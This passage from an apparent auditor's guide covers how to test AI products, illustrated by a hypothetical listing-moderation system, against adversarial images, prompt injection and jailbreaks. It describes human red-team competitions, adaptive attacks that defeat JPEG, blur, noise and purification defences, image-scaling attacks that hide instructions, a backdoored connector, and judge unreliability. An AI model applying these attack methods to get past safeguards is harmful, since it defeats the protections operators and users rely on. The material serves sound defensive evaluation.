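All 12 defences protected text models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to images or audio. The lesson about static tests still applies, because the thirteen cases from 2020 had already shown, in the older field of altered inputs, that tests adaptive only in name can mislead. The best attacker, however, depends on the type of input. Gradients are unreliable on text because words can't change by tiny amounts, and Nasr and colleagues found that people often do better than algorithms there. On images, where pixel values can change by tiny amounts, simple algorithms that need little compute have beaten defences far more reliably than any person could by hand. Carlini and colleagues point out that audio resembles images in this respect, so an auditor should expect similar methods to work on a voice product, although this is an argument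 from similarity and the direct evidence on audio is limited.

### Skilled human testers

For a product like ListingCheck, an auditor needs tests from both automated and human attackers. An automated attack can make subtle changes to every pixel that a person couldn't compute, and people are good at inventing misleading labels, staged scenes or titles that make a knife sound like a kitchen ornament.

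Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow. They report that participants beat all 40 challenges without being told which defences were in place. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries.

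That comparison favors the human testers because it counts a scenario as broken if any of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the automated search gets a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that one tester hired for a week will outperform software. The humans' advantage came from having many people with different ideas, and the strongest test would use both human testers and automated search.

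A system can be vulnerable even when very few attacks on it succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was compromised at least once. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models, so an auditor who tested a closed model with only those 95 would have found no vulnerabilities.

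Competitions like this are becoming routine. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, the security company Gray Swan has worked with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers to run its arena for planted instructions repeatedly since late 2025, including in April, June, July and August 2026. Repeating the competitions helps because last year's attacks become a static test.

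Passing a test by human attackers is stronger evidence the more numerous, skilled, motivated and familiar with the product the testers are. Nasr and colleagues want companies to tell the testers about every defence in the system. If ListingCheck's auditor brings in twenty experienced testers, explains the preprocessing, pays for each successful attack and sees none, that is much better evidence than two of the developer's own staff failing to break the system in a week. It is still little evidence of robustness to subtle pixel changes, which the earlier stages must test.

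### Signs that the attack was at fault

An attack fails either because the product resisted it or because the attack was broken. Broken attacks are common, and Carlini and colleagues set out checks that can expose them. Most of these checks rest on the principle that an attacker with more freedom can't do worse than one with less.

An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, because it can correct its course along the way. If the extra steps don't help, the search is probably following a useless signal. The tester should also double the chosen number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the test stopped too early. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the test ran long enough, but the plateau may be temporary. Against Data Sentinel, the automated attacker of Nasr and colleagues made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial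 successes midway through training and quickly refined them, so a tester who stopped during the flat stretch would have passed the defence.

White-box attacks should break more items than black-box attacks, because someone with the weights can do everything an outsider can and more. Suppose a white-box attack on ListingCheck's bare model breaks 12% of items and an attack that uses only outputs breaks 30%. The true failure rate is at least 30%, and something is wrong with the white-box attack. The usual cause is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless without removing the harmful inputs they would have led to. The tester should compare the attacks item by item, because the white-box attack can have the higher average and still miss a few items that the weaker attack breaks. The main attack also needs repair if random noise finds failures it missed.

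A larger perturbation budget should never reduce an attack's success rate, because it includes every change that the smaller one allowed. With no limit, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a knife with one of a teapot, and a system that still answered "prohibited" would be useless for ordinary listings. If each pixel value may move by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. High reported accuracy at that budget therefore proves that the attack doesn't work.

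It also helps to run the attack on a system known to be weak, such as the product with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there, the auditor can't learn anything from it about the defended version.

Tramèr and colleagues identified a fault that these checks can miss. Every attack maximises some score, and if that score is a poor proxy for success, even a perfect search can end with a high score and no successful attack. Nasr and colleagues encountered a version of this with StruQ, where their attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence about the defence. An auditor can detect this fault only by reading the attempts.

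The checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is good. Carlini and colleagues say a useless defence could probably satisfy their whole list, and a year later thirteen defences were broken even though testing habits had improved.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works. They leave it to later research to measure how much computing power is needed to break it. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way encryption is. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

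Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Risk Under Pressure*. Real attackers have finite budgets and choose profitable attacks. Computer security specialists have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break them, and a defender who makes attacks too expensive may have achieved as much as one who makes them rarer. On this view, a certificate should reflect what real attackers can spend. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) makes a related complaint about fairness: an attack has to work only once, on one version of one model, while people expect a defence to hold everywhere. A narrow claim removes much of that unfairness, since ListingCheck's developer has to defend only what the claim covers.

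To measure cost, Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that each attack used on ten small text models, with at most ten queries per harmful request. They then plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the computing spent so far. One summary figure is the computing needed to reach 50% success, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations):

| Model | Attack | Success within ten queries | TFLOPs to reach 50% |
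|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Gradient-based | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Gradient-based | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Ready-made templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Ready-made templates | 94% | 22.8 |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as many resources against the larger model, but the template attacks needed less than three times as many. A real attacker would use the templates. Resource estimates are therefore useful only if the tester includes attacks that need few resources, and the figure to quote is the lowest one for an attack that works.

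The absolute computing times also give little reason to think attackers would be deterred. The gradient runs took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes each. The counts also exclude the time a person spends designing the attack. The assumption of unlimited computing matters less than the dispute suggests. In the search experiments of Nasr and colleagues, the median number of queries to the first success, among attacks that succeeded, ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence.

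The most useful distinction is probably between limits the defender can enforce and limits it can only hope for. The marketplace can cap uploads, so ListingCheck's claim should include the cap. The marketplace can't control how long a seller runs software at home, so the auditor should assume the seller has plenty of computing power. A developer who wants credit for making attacks expensive can state the cost in the claim, with a date, since computing gets cheaper.

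Both camps can use the same test if the auditor reports success against effort. An invented result for 500 prohibited items might look like this:

| Uploads allowed per item | Items labelled "allowed" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (0.2%) |
| 100 | 4 (0.8%) |
| 1,000 | 8 (1.6%) |
| 10,000 | 55 (11%) |

The claim allows at most 2% with 1,000 uploads, so the observed rate of 1.6% is within the limit, though whether 500 items are enough is a statistical question. The last row shows that the protection depends on the upload cap, which matters to anyone worried about determined sellers with many accounts. Reporting only the 1.6% would have hidden this. The auditor should also report the effort spent designing the attack separately from the effort per item, because an expert may spend a month developing a method that any seller can then copy without repeating that work.

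### The records to demand

When every attack on a system has failed, the record of those attempts is the only evidence of its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues observed that papers which break a defence usually present only the final attack, without explaining how the researchers found it or what they tried before. An auditor should demand the whole history, including abandoned ideas and why the testers dropped each one.

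For every attack, the log should give the product's version and configuration, the number of queries and what the attacker could observe. *Towards Safe World Models* requires all of these for an adaptive evaluation. Carlini and colleagues add the attack's settings and the number of steps, and they prefer a short list of varied, carefully adapted attacks to a large table of similar ones. The log should also record the hours of expert time and the results of the checks for a broken attack. Settings that would help a real attacker can go into a confidential annex.

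The log should record who designed the attacks, their ties to the developer, and what they knew about the defence. Nasr and colleagues think that whoever builds a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses, but Carlini and colleagues warn that people easily persuade themselves that their own defence works. An auditor can therefore accept any successful attack from the developer's own engineers and give their failed attacks little weight. The auditor's preregistered criteria can also state what each outcome would mean, as the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does.

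An auditor should scrutinise how the tester judged success as closely as the attack itself. For ListingCheck, the tester can judge success mostly from the label, and a person only has to confirm that the item is still recognisable. For open-ended answers, testers usually use another model as the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had marked as harmful. With the worst judge, a product that failed half the time could show a failure rate of about 3%. Harmless-looking text around the harmful part also fooled these judges between 57% and 100% of the time.

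The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models appears more robust. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which attack success was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a scoring method that avoids false alarms but misses some real successes. That is sensible for researchers who might exaggerate their attacks, but an auditor should prefer false alarms, because a missed success can make a certificate false.

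The remedy is to have people check a random sample without seeing the automated verdicts. *SynChain* (2026) did this for 100 runs of attacks on AI agents. People and the automated judge agreed on 96, and the judge raised false alarms on the other four. An auditor can use such a judge if the sample comes from the audit itself.

The auditor also has to record in the log what each of the defence's filters could read during the test, and confirm that it reads the same thing in production. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports on a guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the testers had put into one of its internal slots. The attack, the prompts and the judge were the same each time, so a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem.

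## Input-transformation defences tested with and without the attacker's knowledge

ListingCheck resizes and compresses every photograph before the model sees it, because the model needs images of a standard size. Some developers add a similar step specifically to disrupt adversarial inputs. This input-transformation defence requires no retraining and can be added to almost any product. However, a defence that performs very well in testing can fail once the attacker knows about it.

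### How a transformation spoils an attack

An attack that adjusts an image in many small steps ends with a finely tuned perturbation. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, found that attacks on image captioning and question answering did more damage when the search took more steps and could make smaller adjustments. They also found that the difference between an altered image and the clean one was slight at the input, grew from layer to layer in the vision encoder and persisted in the language model. Weakening the perturbation's fine detail at the input can therefore prevent a large error in the output.

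JPEG compression discards fine variation that people hardly notice, and a subtle perturbation consists largely of such variation. Quantisation, also called bit-depth reduction, rounds each brightness value to a coarser scale. If the scale has steps of 16, both 137 and 140 become 144, so raising 137 by 3 has no effect. But 135 becomes 128, so lowering 137 by 2 changes the rounded value by 16. Quantisation works much better against a perturbation that ignores the rounding than against one that an attacker has designed around it.

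Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which cancels small variations in pixel values. Some versions give more weight to neighbours of a similar colour, so that edges stay sharp.

Random noise works because the encoder's representation of an altered image is less stable than that of a clean one. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added noise to both kinds of image and found that the representations of the altered images moved much further, back towards those of the clean originals. With the CLIP encoder, the similarity between the altered and original images' representations rose from 0.53 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

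Shifting, rotating or rescaling an image moves its pixels relative to the grid of patches into which the encoder cuts it. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shifts on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model whose patches are 14 pixels wide. In one example, shifting an altered image by 3 pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 did not. Across a set of questions, LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models recovered much less when the shift was exactly one or two patch widths. Shifting doesn't change the pixel values, so the attack must depend heavily on where each pixel falls within its patch.

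Diffusion purification is the most elaborate family of these defences. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. The defence adds enough random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, uses the diffusion model to clean the image, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier.

All these methods try to preserve whatever a person can see in the picture, so they will probably also preserve a misleading note taped to a knife. Even a perfect result against subtle perturbations would therefore leave ListingCheck open to its easiest attack.

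### Attacking the model or the whole system

Let F be the model and t the transformation, so that the product's answer to an altered image is F(t(x + δ)). An attacker who doesn't know about t looks for

max L(F(x + δ), y), for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L measures how wrong the answer is, as before. The attacker then submits the result to a product that does include t. An attacker who knows about t looks for

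max of the average over t of L(F(t(x + δ)), y), for all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget, the model and the test images can be identical in both cases. The first attacker simply solves the wrong problem.

An auditor can't tell from the usual access labels which problem a tester solved. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues give the attacker full white-box access, but to the undefended model. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the deployed model's architecture, weights and gradients but doesn't know what the operator does to the image. These two attackers are nearly the same, although one is called white-box and the other black-box. An auditor should therefore ignore the label and ask for the formula of the problem the tester solved.

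The average in the second formula is there because many defences are random. Suppose a defence picks one of ten shifts for each upload. One perturbation causes a wrong answer with only one of the shifts, and another does so with eight. An attacker who tunes against a single draw may settle on the first, which works one time in ten. Expectation over transformation avoids this by drawing several transformations at every step of the search, computing the error for each and following the average:

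(1/K) × [L(F(t₁(x + δ)), y) + … + L(F(t_K(x + δ)), y)]

A larger K costs more computing but gives the search a steadier direction.

Backward-pass approximation addresses a different obstacle. To compute a gradient, software runs the system forwards and then works backwards, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, since changing the input from 137 to 138 leaves the output at 144, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The attacker therefore keeps the real rounding on the forward run but replaces it on the way back with a smooth step that has a similar effect. The simplest replacement treats the output as equal to the input. This is inexact, but it gives the right direction because a brighter input does give a brighter output over a wider range.

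When an attacker has to approximate part of a defence, a poor approximation weakens the attack. Chen and colleagues used exact gradients wherever their defence allowed and approximated only the operation that selects similar neighbours. To compare their defence with others, they used a cruder approximation that treats an entire defence as if it changed nothing. An auditor should prefer the finer approximation and count an attack as successful only if it works when the image passes through the real defence.

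### The record since 2018

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, cropping with rescaling, and two methods that rebuild the image, one from a random selection of its pixels and the other from patches of clean images. They regarded the randomness of the last two and their lack of a usable gradient as strengths. The same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward-pass approximation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They combined it with averaging over random draws and reduced the accuracy of these defences to 0%.

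Estimates of diffusion purification's robust accuracy fell under later evaluations, although the method had seemed to be an exception to this history. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) recounts the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original evaluation reported 70.64%. A later one computed full gradients through the purifier, averaged over its random draws, and got 46.84%. Another group got 45.83%. The close agreement between these two later estimates, from different groups, is good evidence that the original attack was too weak.

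But they don't prove that 46% is the true figure. A further test controlled the randomness so that the attacker worked against a fixed purifier, and robust accuracy dropped to 16.8%.

Liu and Wei explain the difference by splitting the measured robustness of a random purifier into two parts:

measured robustness = robustness with the randomness fixed + remainder due to randomness

Liu and Wei consider the first part genuine. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier moves similar images closer together. It shrank a cloud of slightly different versions of one picture from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24, and a small perturbation shrinks with the cloud. The second part arises because the purifier keeps changing, which leaves the attacker following poor gradients. The purifier's internal randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did. They find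 that averaging over random draws, which had become the standard remedy, doesn't fully remove this obstacle.

They also find that purification doesn't restore the original picture, contrary to the usual explanation of why it works. In one set of tests, purification increased the distance between altered and clean images from 1.08 to 3.64 and reduced a measure of visible similarity from 0.965 to 0.796. A developer who shows an auditor clean-looking purified pictures therefore provides very little evidence of robustness.

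Whether 46% or 16.8% is the right figure depends on the threat model. If a service draws new random numbers for every upload, the lower figure assumes an attacker who knows them in advance, which no customer can. But the randomness hampered the search that produced the higher figure, and a better search might find more successful attacks. Robust accuracy against an attacker who can't predict the draw is therefore at most about 46% and could be well below that. An auditor should ask for both figures. The percentages come from a classifier of small images and don't carry over to a multimodal product, but measuring a random defence poses the same problem there.

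### A direct comparison of the two attackers

The clearest before-and-after figures for a multimodal system come from *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The attacker publishes a poisoned connector, and a developer unknowingly builds it into a product. An altered image can then make the product output a sentence the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues tested three ordinary defences placed in front of such a system, first against images made without regard to the defence and then against images optimised through it.

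| Defence | Setting | Success, defence ignored | Success, defence taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG compression | Quality 30 | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Blur | Weak | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Blur | Medium | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Blur | Strong | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
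| Bit-depth reduction | 4 bits | 0.0% | 99.0% |

In six of the nine rows, the defence is perfect in the first test, but the informed attacker succeeds between 82.5% and 99.0% of the time. No statistical analysis of the first column could have predicted these success rates.

The attacker needed only standard methods: a smooth approximation of JPEG compression, the exact gradient of the blur and a stand-in for the rounding. The finished images then went through the real defence. Heavier compression reduced the attack's success rate from 93.0% to 82.5%, which is not enough to certify a product. The defences also lowered caption quality by between 0.003 and 0.014, on a measure where clean images scored 0.185.

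Bit-depth reduction performed poorly against the uninformed attacker because rounding to six bits barely changes a perturbation as large as the attack allowed. Six bits leave 64 levels, about 4 brightness steps apart, while the attack could move each value by up to 32 steps.

One reason not to apply these percentages to ordinary attacks is that the 32/255 budget is eight times the 4/255 in ListingCheck's claim. The planted backdoor also gives the attacker an easier target. With no defence in place, the backdoor attack succeeded in 99.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for ordinary optimisation of images against a clean connector. The three defences were also fixed, and the attacker knew the exact setting. A defence that changes at random from one image to the next should be harder to beat, and SmoothShift is a recent attempt to build one.

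### SmoothShift

For each image, SmoothShift picks one of three smoothing methods and then one of three spatial changes: a shift with wraparound, a rotation or a rescaling. It also draws the settings at random. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B with images that they had optimised against the undefended model, at a budget of 4/255:

| Test set | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | SmoothShift, clean | SmoothShift, attacked |
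|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.13 | 14.95 | 114.25 | 101.94 |
| Flickr30k captions | 82.45 | 8.38 | 80.14 | 66.18 |
| TextVQA questions | 48.61% | 10.92% | 45.78% | 42.42% |
| VQAv2 questions | 76.40% | 30.34% | 75.71% | 69.78% |
| Average | 80.65 | 16.15 | 78.97 | 70.08 |

The defence raises the average score under attack from 16.15 to 70.08, compared with 80.65 for the undefended model on clean images. No other defence in the comparison exceeded 61.47. These gains are large for a method that needs no training and only slightly reduces performance on clean inputs.

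The average needs care because it mixes two scales. The caption scores are CIDEr values, which measure how closely a caption resembles human-written ones and can exceed 100, while the other two rows are percentages of correct answers. For the two question sets alone, accuracy rises from 20.6% to 56.1%, compared with 62.5% on clean images. Chen and colleagues used the full test sets for clean inputs but 500 images per set for the attacks, so the gap between the clean and attacked columns is approximate.

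Both parts of the defence help, but the spatial changes contribute more. On COCO, smoothing alone gives 65.30 under attack, while spatial changes alone give 93.95. The ranking holds on two other model families. Even at 32/255, SmoothShift keeps 24.18% on TextVQA, compared with 2.20% undefended. It also came first in captioning under each of eight attack methods.

All eight of those attacks were run without accounting for the defence, as were the attacks on the other models. Using many attacks shows that the result doesn't depend on one algorithm, but it doesn't test SmoothShift against an attacker who takes it into account. Chen and colleagues tested that separately, in two ways.

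In the first test, an attack tuned to one shift was most effective when the defence applied that same shift and generally weaker when it applied a different one. A random shift therefore helps against an attacker who guesses a single shift, but a competent attacker would average over the possible shifts.

In the second test, on 500 TextVQA questions, Chen and colleagues combined averaging with backward-pass approximation and drew fresh settings every time they computed the error. They write that this attack "partially circumvents" the defence. Accuracy generally fell further as they averaged over more draws, but it stayed above that of the undefended model at both 2/255 and 4/255.

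Staying above the undefended model is a low bar, since that model scored 10.92% at 4/255. The trend is more worrying, because accuracy generally fell further as attack effort increased. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to double the effort and see whether the result changes. The curve therefore gives an upper limit on the defence's robustness but doesn't show where the decline ends. The test also covered only one of the four data sets, so there is no defence-aware average to compare with 70.08. SmoothShift probably does make an informed attacker's work harder, but an auditor could not use the headline figure for a product whose users may learn how it prepares images.

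### Noise and robust encoders

Malik and colleagues tested a simpler random defence, plain noise, alongside the main alternative of building the model around an encoder that itself resists attacks. They tested both on LLaVA, so their results allow an unusually direct comparison of two kinds of evidence.

They start with the encoders. Two existing methods, FARE and Sim-CLIP, apply adversarial training to the finished CLIP encoder but keep its outputs close to the original, so that a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead took AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder that its developers had trained on attacked images and their captions at web scale, and trained a multimodal model around it. Every attack in this comparison used the full gradients of the complete model. The table gives averages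 over two captioning sets and four question sets, with a stronger attack at 8/255:

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 13.12% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on labelled photographs only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60% | 10.12% |
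| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the rest of the model | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44% | 30.19% |

A single run of a standard attack made FARE look about three times as robust as a stronger attack did at the same budget. FARE scored 38.98 on captions against the standard attack but only 13.03 against the stronger one, which used several reference answers and retried the images on which earlier attempts had failed.

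Testing a model with images optimised against a different model was even more misleading. In a related experiment at 4/255, FARE scored 117.39 on COCO captions, almost the same as its clean score, when the team optimised the images against standard CLIP. It scored 35.43 when the team optimised them against FARE itself.

Adversarial training doesn't make a model robust if its encoder is fragile. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with standard CLIP, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the stronger attack stayed at zero. It helped only when they started from a robust encoder and kept it frozen. Updating the encoder during this stage cut the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

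To predict which encoders are worth using, the team fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's outputs to CLIP's and checked whether the result could still recognise objects under a mild attack. Encoders trained on attacked images with captions did well, while those trained only on labelled photographs did poorly. This is a useful shortcut for a developer, but an auditor would still have to test the finished product.

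The robust encoder also gave some protection outside captioning and question answering. The team paired altered images with about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the standard model produced 573 toxic answers and the best robust version produced 196. FARE produced 274 at that budget, but at 128/255 it produced 626, more than the standard model's 541. A defence can therefore do worse than no defence at budgets outside the range it was trained for.

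Making the model robust to attacks also made it less robust to some ordinary conditions. Between the mildest and the most severe fog, the COCO caption score fell by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and by 14% with standard CLIP. For changes in contrast, the losses were 95% and 31%. AdvXLCLIP-L did better under JPEG compression, losing 3% compared with 11% for standard CLIP. An auditor who tested only clean photographs would have missed the larger losses in fog.

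Adding noise to the standard model's input raised its performance under the stronger attack from near zero to a level comparable with the robust models, and left its performance on clean images largely intact. Rewording the prompt to warn the model about altered images gave only marginal gains. Noise helped models with robust encoders less, because their representations of clean and altered images were already about 95% similar.

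Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over several noisy copies of the image, drawn from a range that covered the noise in use. The defence still helped substantially, but they say the gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. They present noise as a practical defence against someone who doesn't know what the operator does to the image, and they warn in their appendix that an attacker with that knowledge could craft images that get around it.

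This caution seems right, given what Liu and Wei found about purification. Averaging over random draws may not fully solve the attacker's search problem, so some of the remaining gain may be due to a weak attack. An attacker who could predict the noise or search through it more effectively might remove that part of the gain. Nobody has yet measured how large that part is for noise on a multimodal model.

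Noise and robust encoders therefore scored similarly, but the evidence for the encoder is stronger. Its score comes from an attack with full access to everything that affected the answer, while the score for noise depends partly on what the attacker doesn't know or can't compute. An auditor with both results should rely more on the encoder, although its advocates produced its figures and a stronger attack might lower them.

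### When preprocessing creates the weakness

A transformation can also create a new vulnerability. Some methods of shrinking a photograph compute each new pixel from only a few of the original ones, so many original pixels have little or no effect on the result. An attacker who knows the method can hide a second picture in the pixels that do affect it, so that the user sees a harmless picture and the model receives the hidden one. Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack on commercial products.

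This attack differs from the others in this section because the model correctly interprets the image it receives. A robust encoder would read the hidden instructions just as accurately.

Other steps carry a similar risk in principle, since blurring and compression also mean that the model receives a different image from the one the user sees. Enlarging an image on a fixed-size canvas, as SmoothShift sometimes does, cuts off its edges, where a seller might place a prohibited item. No published test shows that this works against SmoothShift, but an auditor could check it in an afternoon.

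The general check is to save the image as the encoder receives it and have people compare it with the upload. For ListingCheck, the human reviewer should see both versions. A developer can reduce the risk by rejecting oversized images instead of shrinking them, or by showing users the image the model will receive.

### What each result supports

| Result | What an auditor may infer | What stays open |
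|---|---|---|
| Images made on the bare model still succeed | The defence fails, and stronger attacks would add little | Whether another setting would do better |
| Images made on the bare model fail | The defence works against people who don't know about it | Every informed attacker |
| An attack tuned to one random setting fails against others | Guessing a single setting is a poor strategy | Attackers who average over settings |
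| Some gain survives averaging and backward-pass approximation | The defence hinders this informed attack at this effort | Better searches, and attackers who can predict the draw |
| Some gain survives with the randomness fixed and known | This part of the protection doesn't depend on chance or secrecy | Stronger attacks and other kinds of alteration |

Some attackers will prepare images on a public model and never learn what the operator does to uploads, and a developer may use the second row to support a claim about them alone. But that claim depends on a secret that an employee or a job advert could reveal, or that a patient customer could work out, and the certificate has to say so. The second row can't support ListingCheck's claim, which assumes the seller knows how the service prepares photographs.

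For a product that relies on a transformation, the auditor should ask for accuracy on clean images with and without the defence, and for accuracy under attack in three conditions: no defence, an attack that ignores the defence, and an attack designed for it. Suppose the accuracies under attack are 10%, 60% and 30%, respectively. The defence appears to add 50 percentage points, but adds only 20 against the attack designed for it. The certificate should report 30% as an upper limit on accuracy under attack. Testing should continue if averaging over twice as many random draws would lower that figure.

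A surviving gain supports a claim that the defence reduced the success of a particular attack, which is much less than a claim that the product is robust. With the invented figures above, an auditor could write:

> The random-blur step raised accuracy from 10% to 30% on 500 test images that testers altered by up to 4/255 per pixel value. The testers knew how the step works and averaged over its random settings, and doubling the number of random draws did not lower accuracy further. The finding does not cover attackers who can predict the settings, stronger search methods, or words and objects placed in the scene. Accuracy was 60% on images made to attack the undefended model, but that result does not support this claim.

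## Sample size, repeated attempts and error rates

In the invented ListingCheck result, attackers got 8 of 500 prohibited items labelled "allowed", using up to 1,000 uploads per item. That is a success rate of 1.6%, below the claimed limit of 2%. But a different sample of 500 items could easily have produced 5 or 12 successes, so the auditor has to work out which true rates are compatible with 8 successes in 500.

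### From a count to an upper bound

The usual tool is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. It assumes that the items are independent random draws from one population, and that the attack succeeds on an unknown share p of that population. For k successes in n items, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

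Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With no successes in 500 items, only one term remains, (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of items gives almost the same answer.)

| Successes in 500 items | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
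| 8 | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The ListingCheck result therefore doesn't support the claim at this confidence level, because the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. With 500 items, the auditor could accept at most 4 successes. If the observed rate stayed at 1.6%, the auditor would need about 3,500 items to bring the bound below 2%.

Many papers calculate confidence intervals for the attack success rate using a normal approximation. When no attack succeeds, the simplest version gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the rate is exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such methods for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items.

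Even an exact bound from a result of 0 in 500 limits only how often the same attack, with the same effort, would succeed on similar items. A better attack could succeed far more often. For example, the search by Nasr and colleagues beat GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time after their fixed attack had never succeeded. Testing a weak attack on a larger sample only makes the estimate of that attack's success rate more precise.

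Attack success rates are comparable only if they are scored accurately and share a definition of success, a population of requests and a set of conditions on the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* draws an analogy to medicine, where nobody would compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

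1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each upload has a p = 0.1% chance of evading the system, a seller who makes N = 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that looks negligible for one upload is therefore alarming when a seller can keep trying.

This also means that one trial has to be one item with its full allowance of uploads. Suppose an auditor uploads each of 500 items once and sees no success. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.6% per upload. If every upload carried that risk, a seller with 1,000 uploads would succeed 99.75% of the time, so the test would provide almost no evidence for a claim of robustness against 1,000 uploads.

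Real items also differ in difficulty. An average of 0.1% per upload could mean that every item carries the same small risk, so 63% of items will get through at least once if each is uploaded 1,000 times. It could also mean that one item in 1,000 always gets through and the others never do, so the share that gets through stays at 0.1% however often the items are uploaded. The auditor needs per-item results to tell these cases apart.

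Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used such differences to forecast the effect of more attempts. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests on two text models and predicted how many requests would succeed within 1,000. A naive forecast that assigned each request its observed rate missed by 12 percentage points on average, almost always on the low side. One reason is that a request with no success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of zero however long the attacker continues. Their own method missed by 1.7 points, using the formula

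rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

where the results for each request determine α. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that the model still resists.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the exponent is fixed. In a model fitted to five small open text models, the exponent rises with the number of attempts, so a forecast that holds it constant would eventually overstate the system's safety. An auditor can use a forecast to decide whether a longer test is worth the money, but a claim that allows 1,000 uploads needs a test with that many.

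### Evidence from text, images and audio

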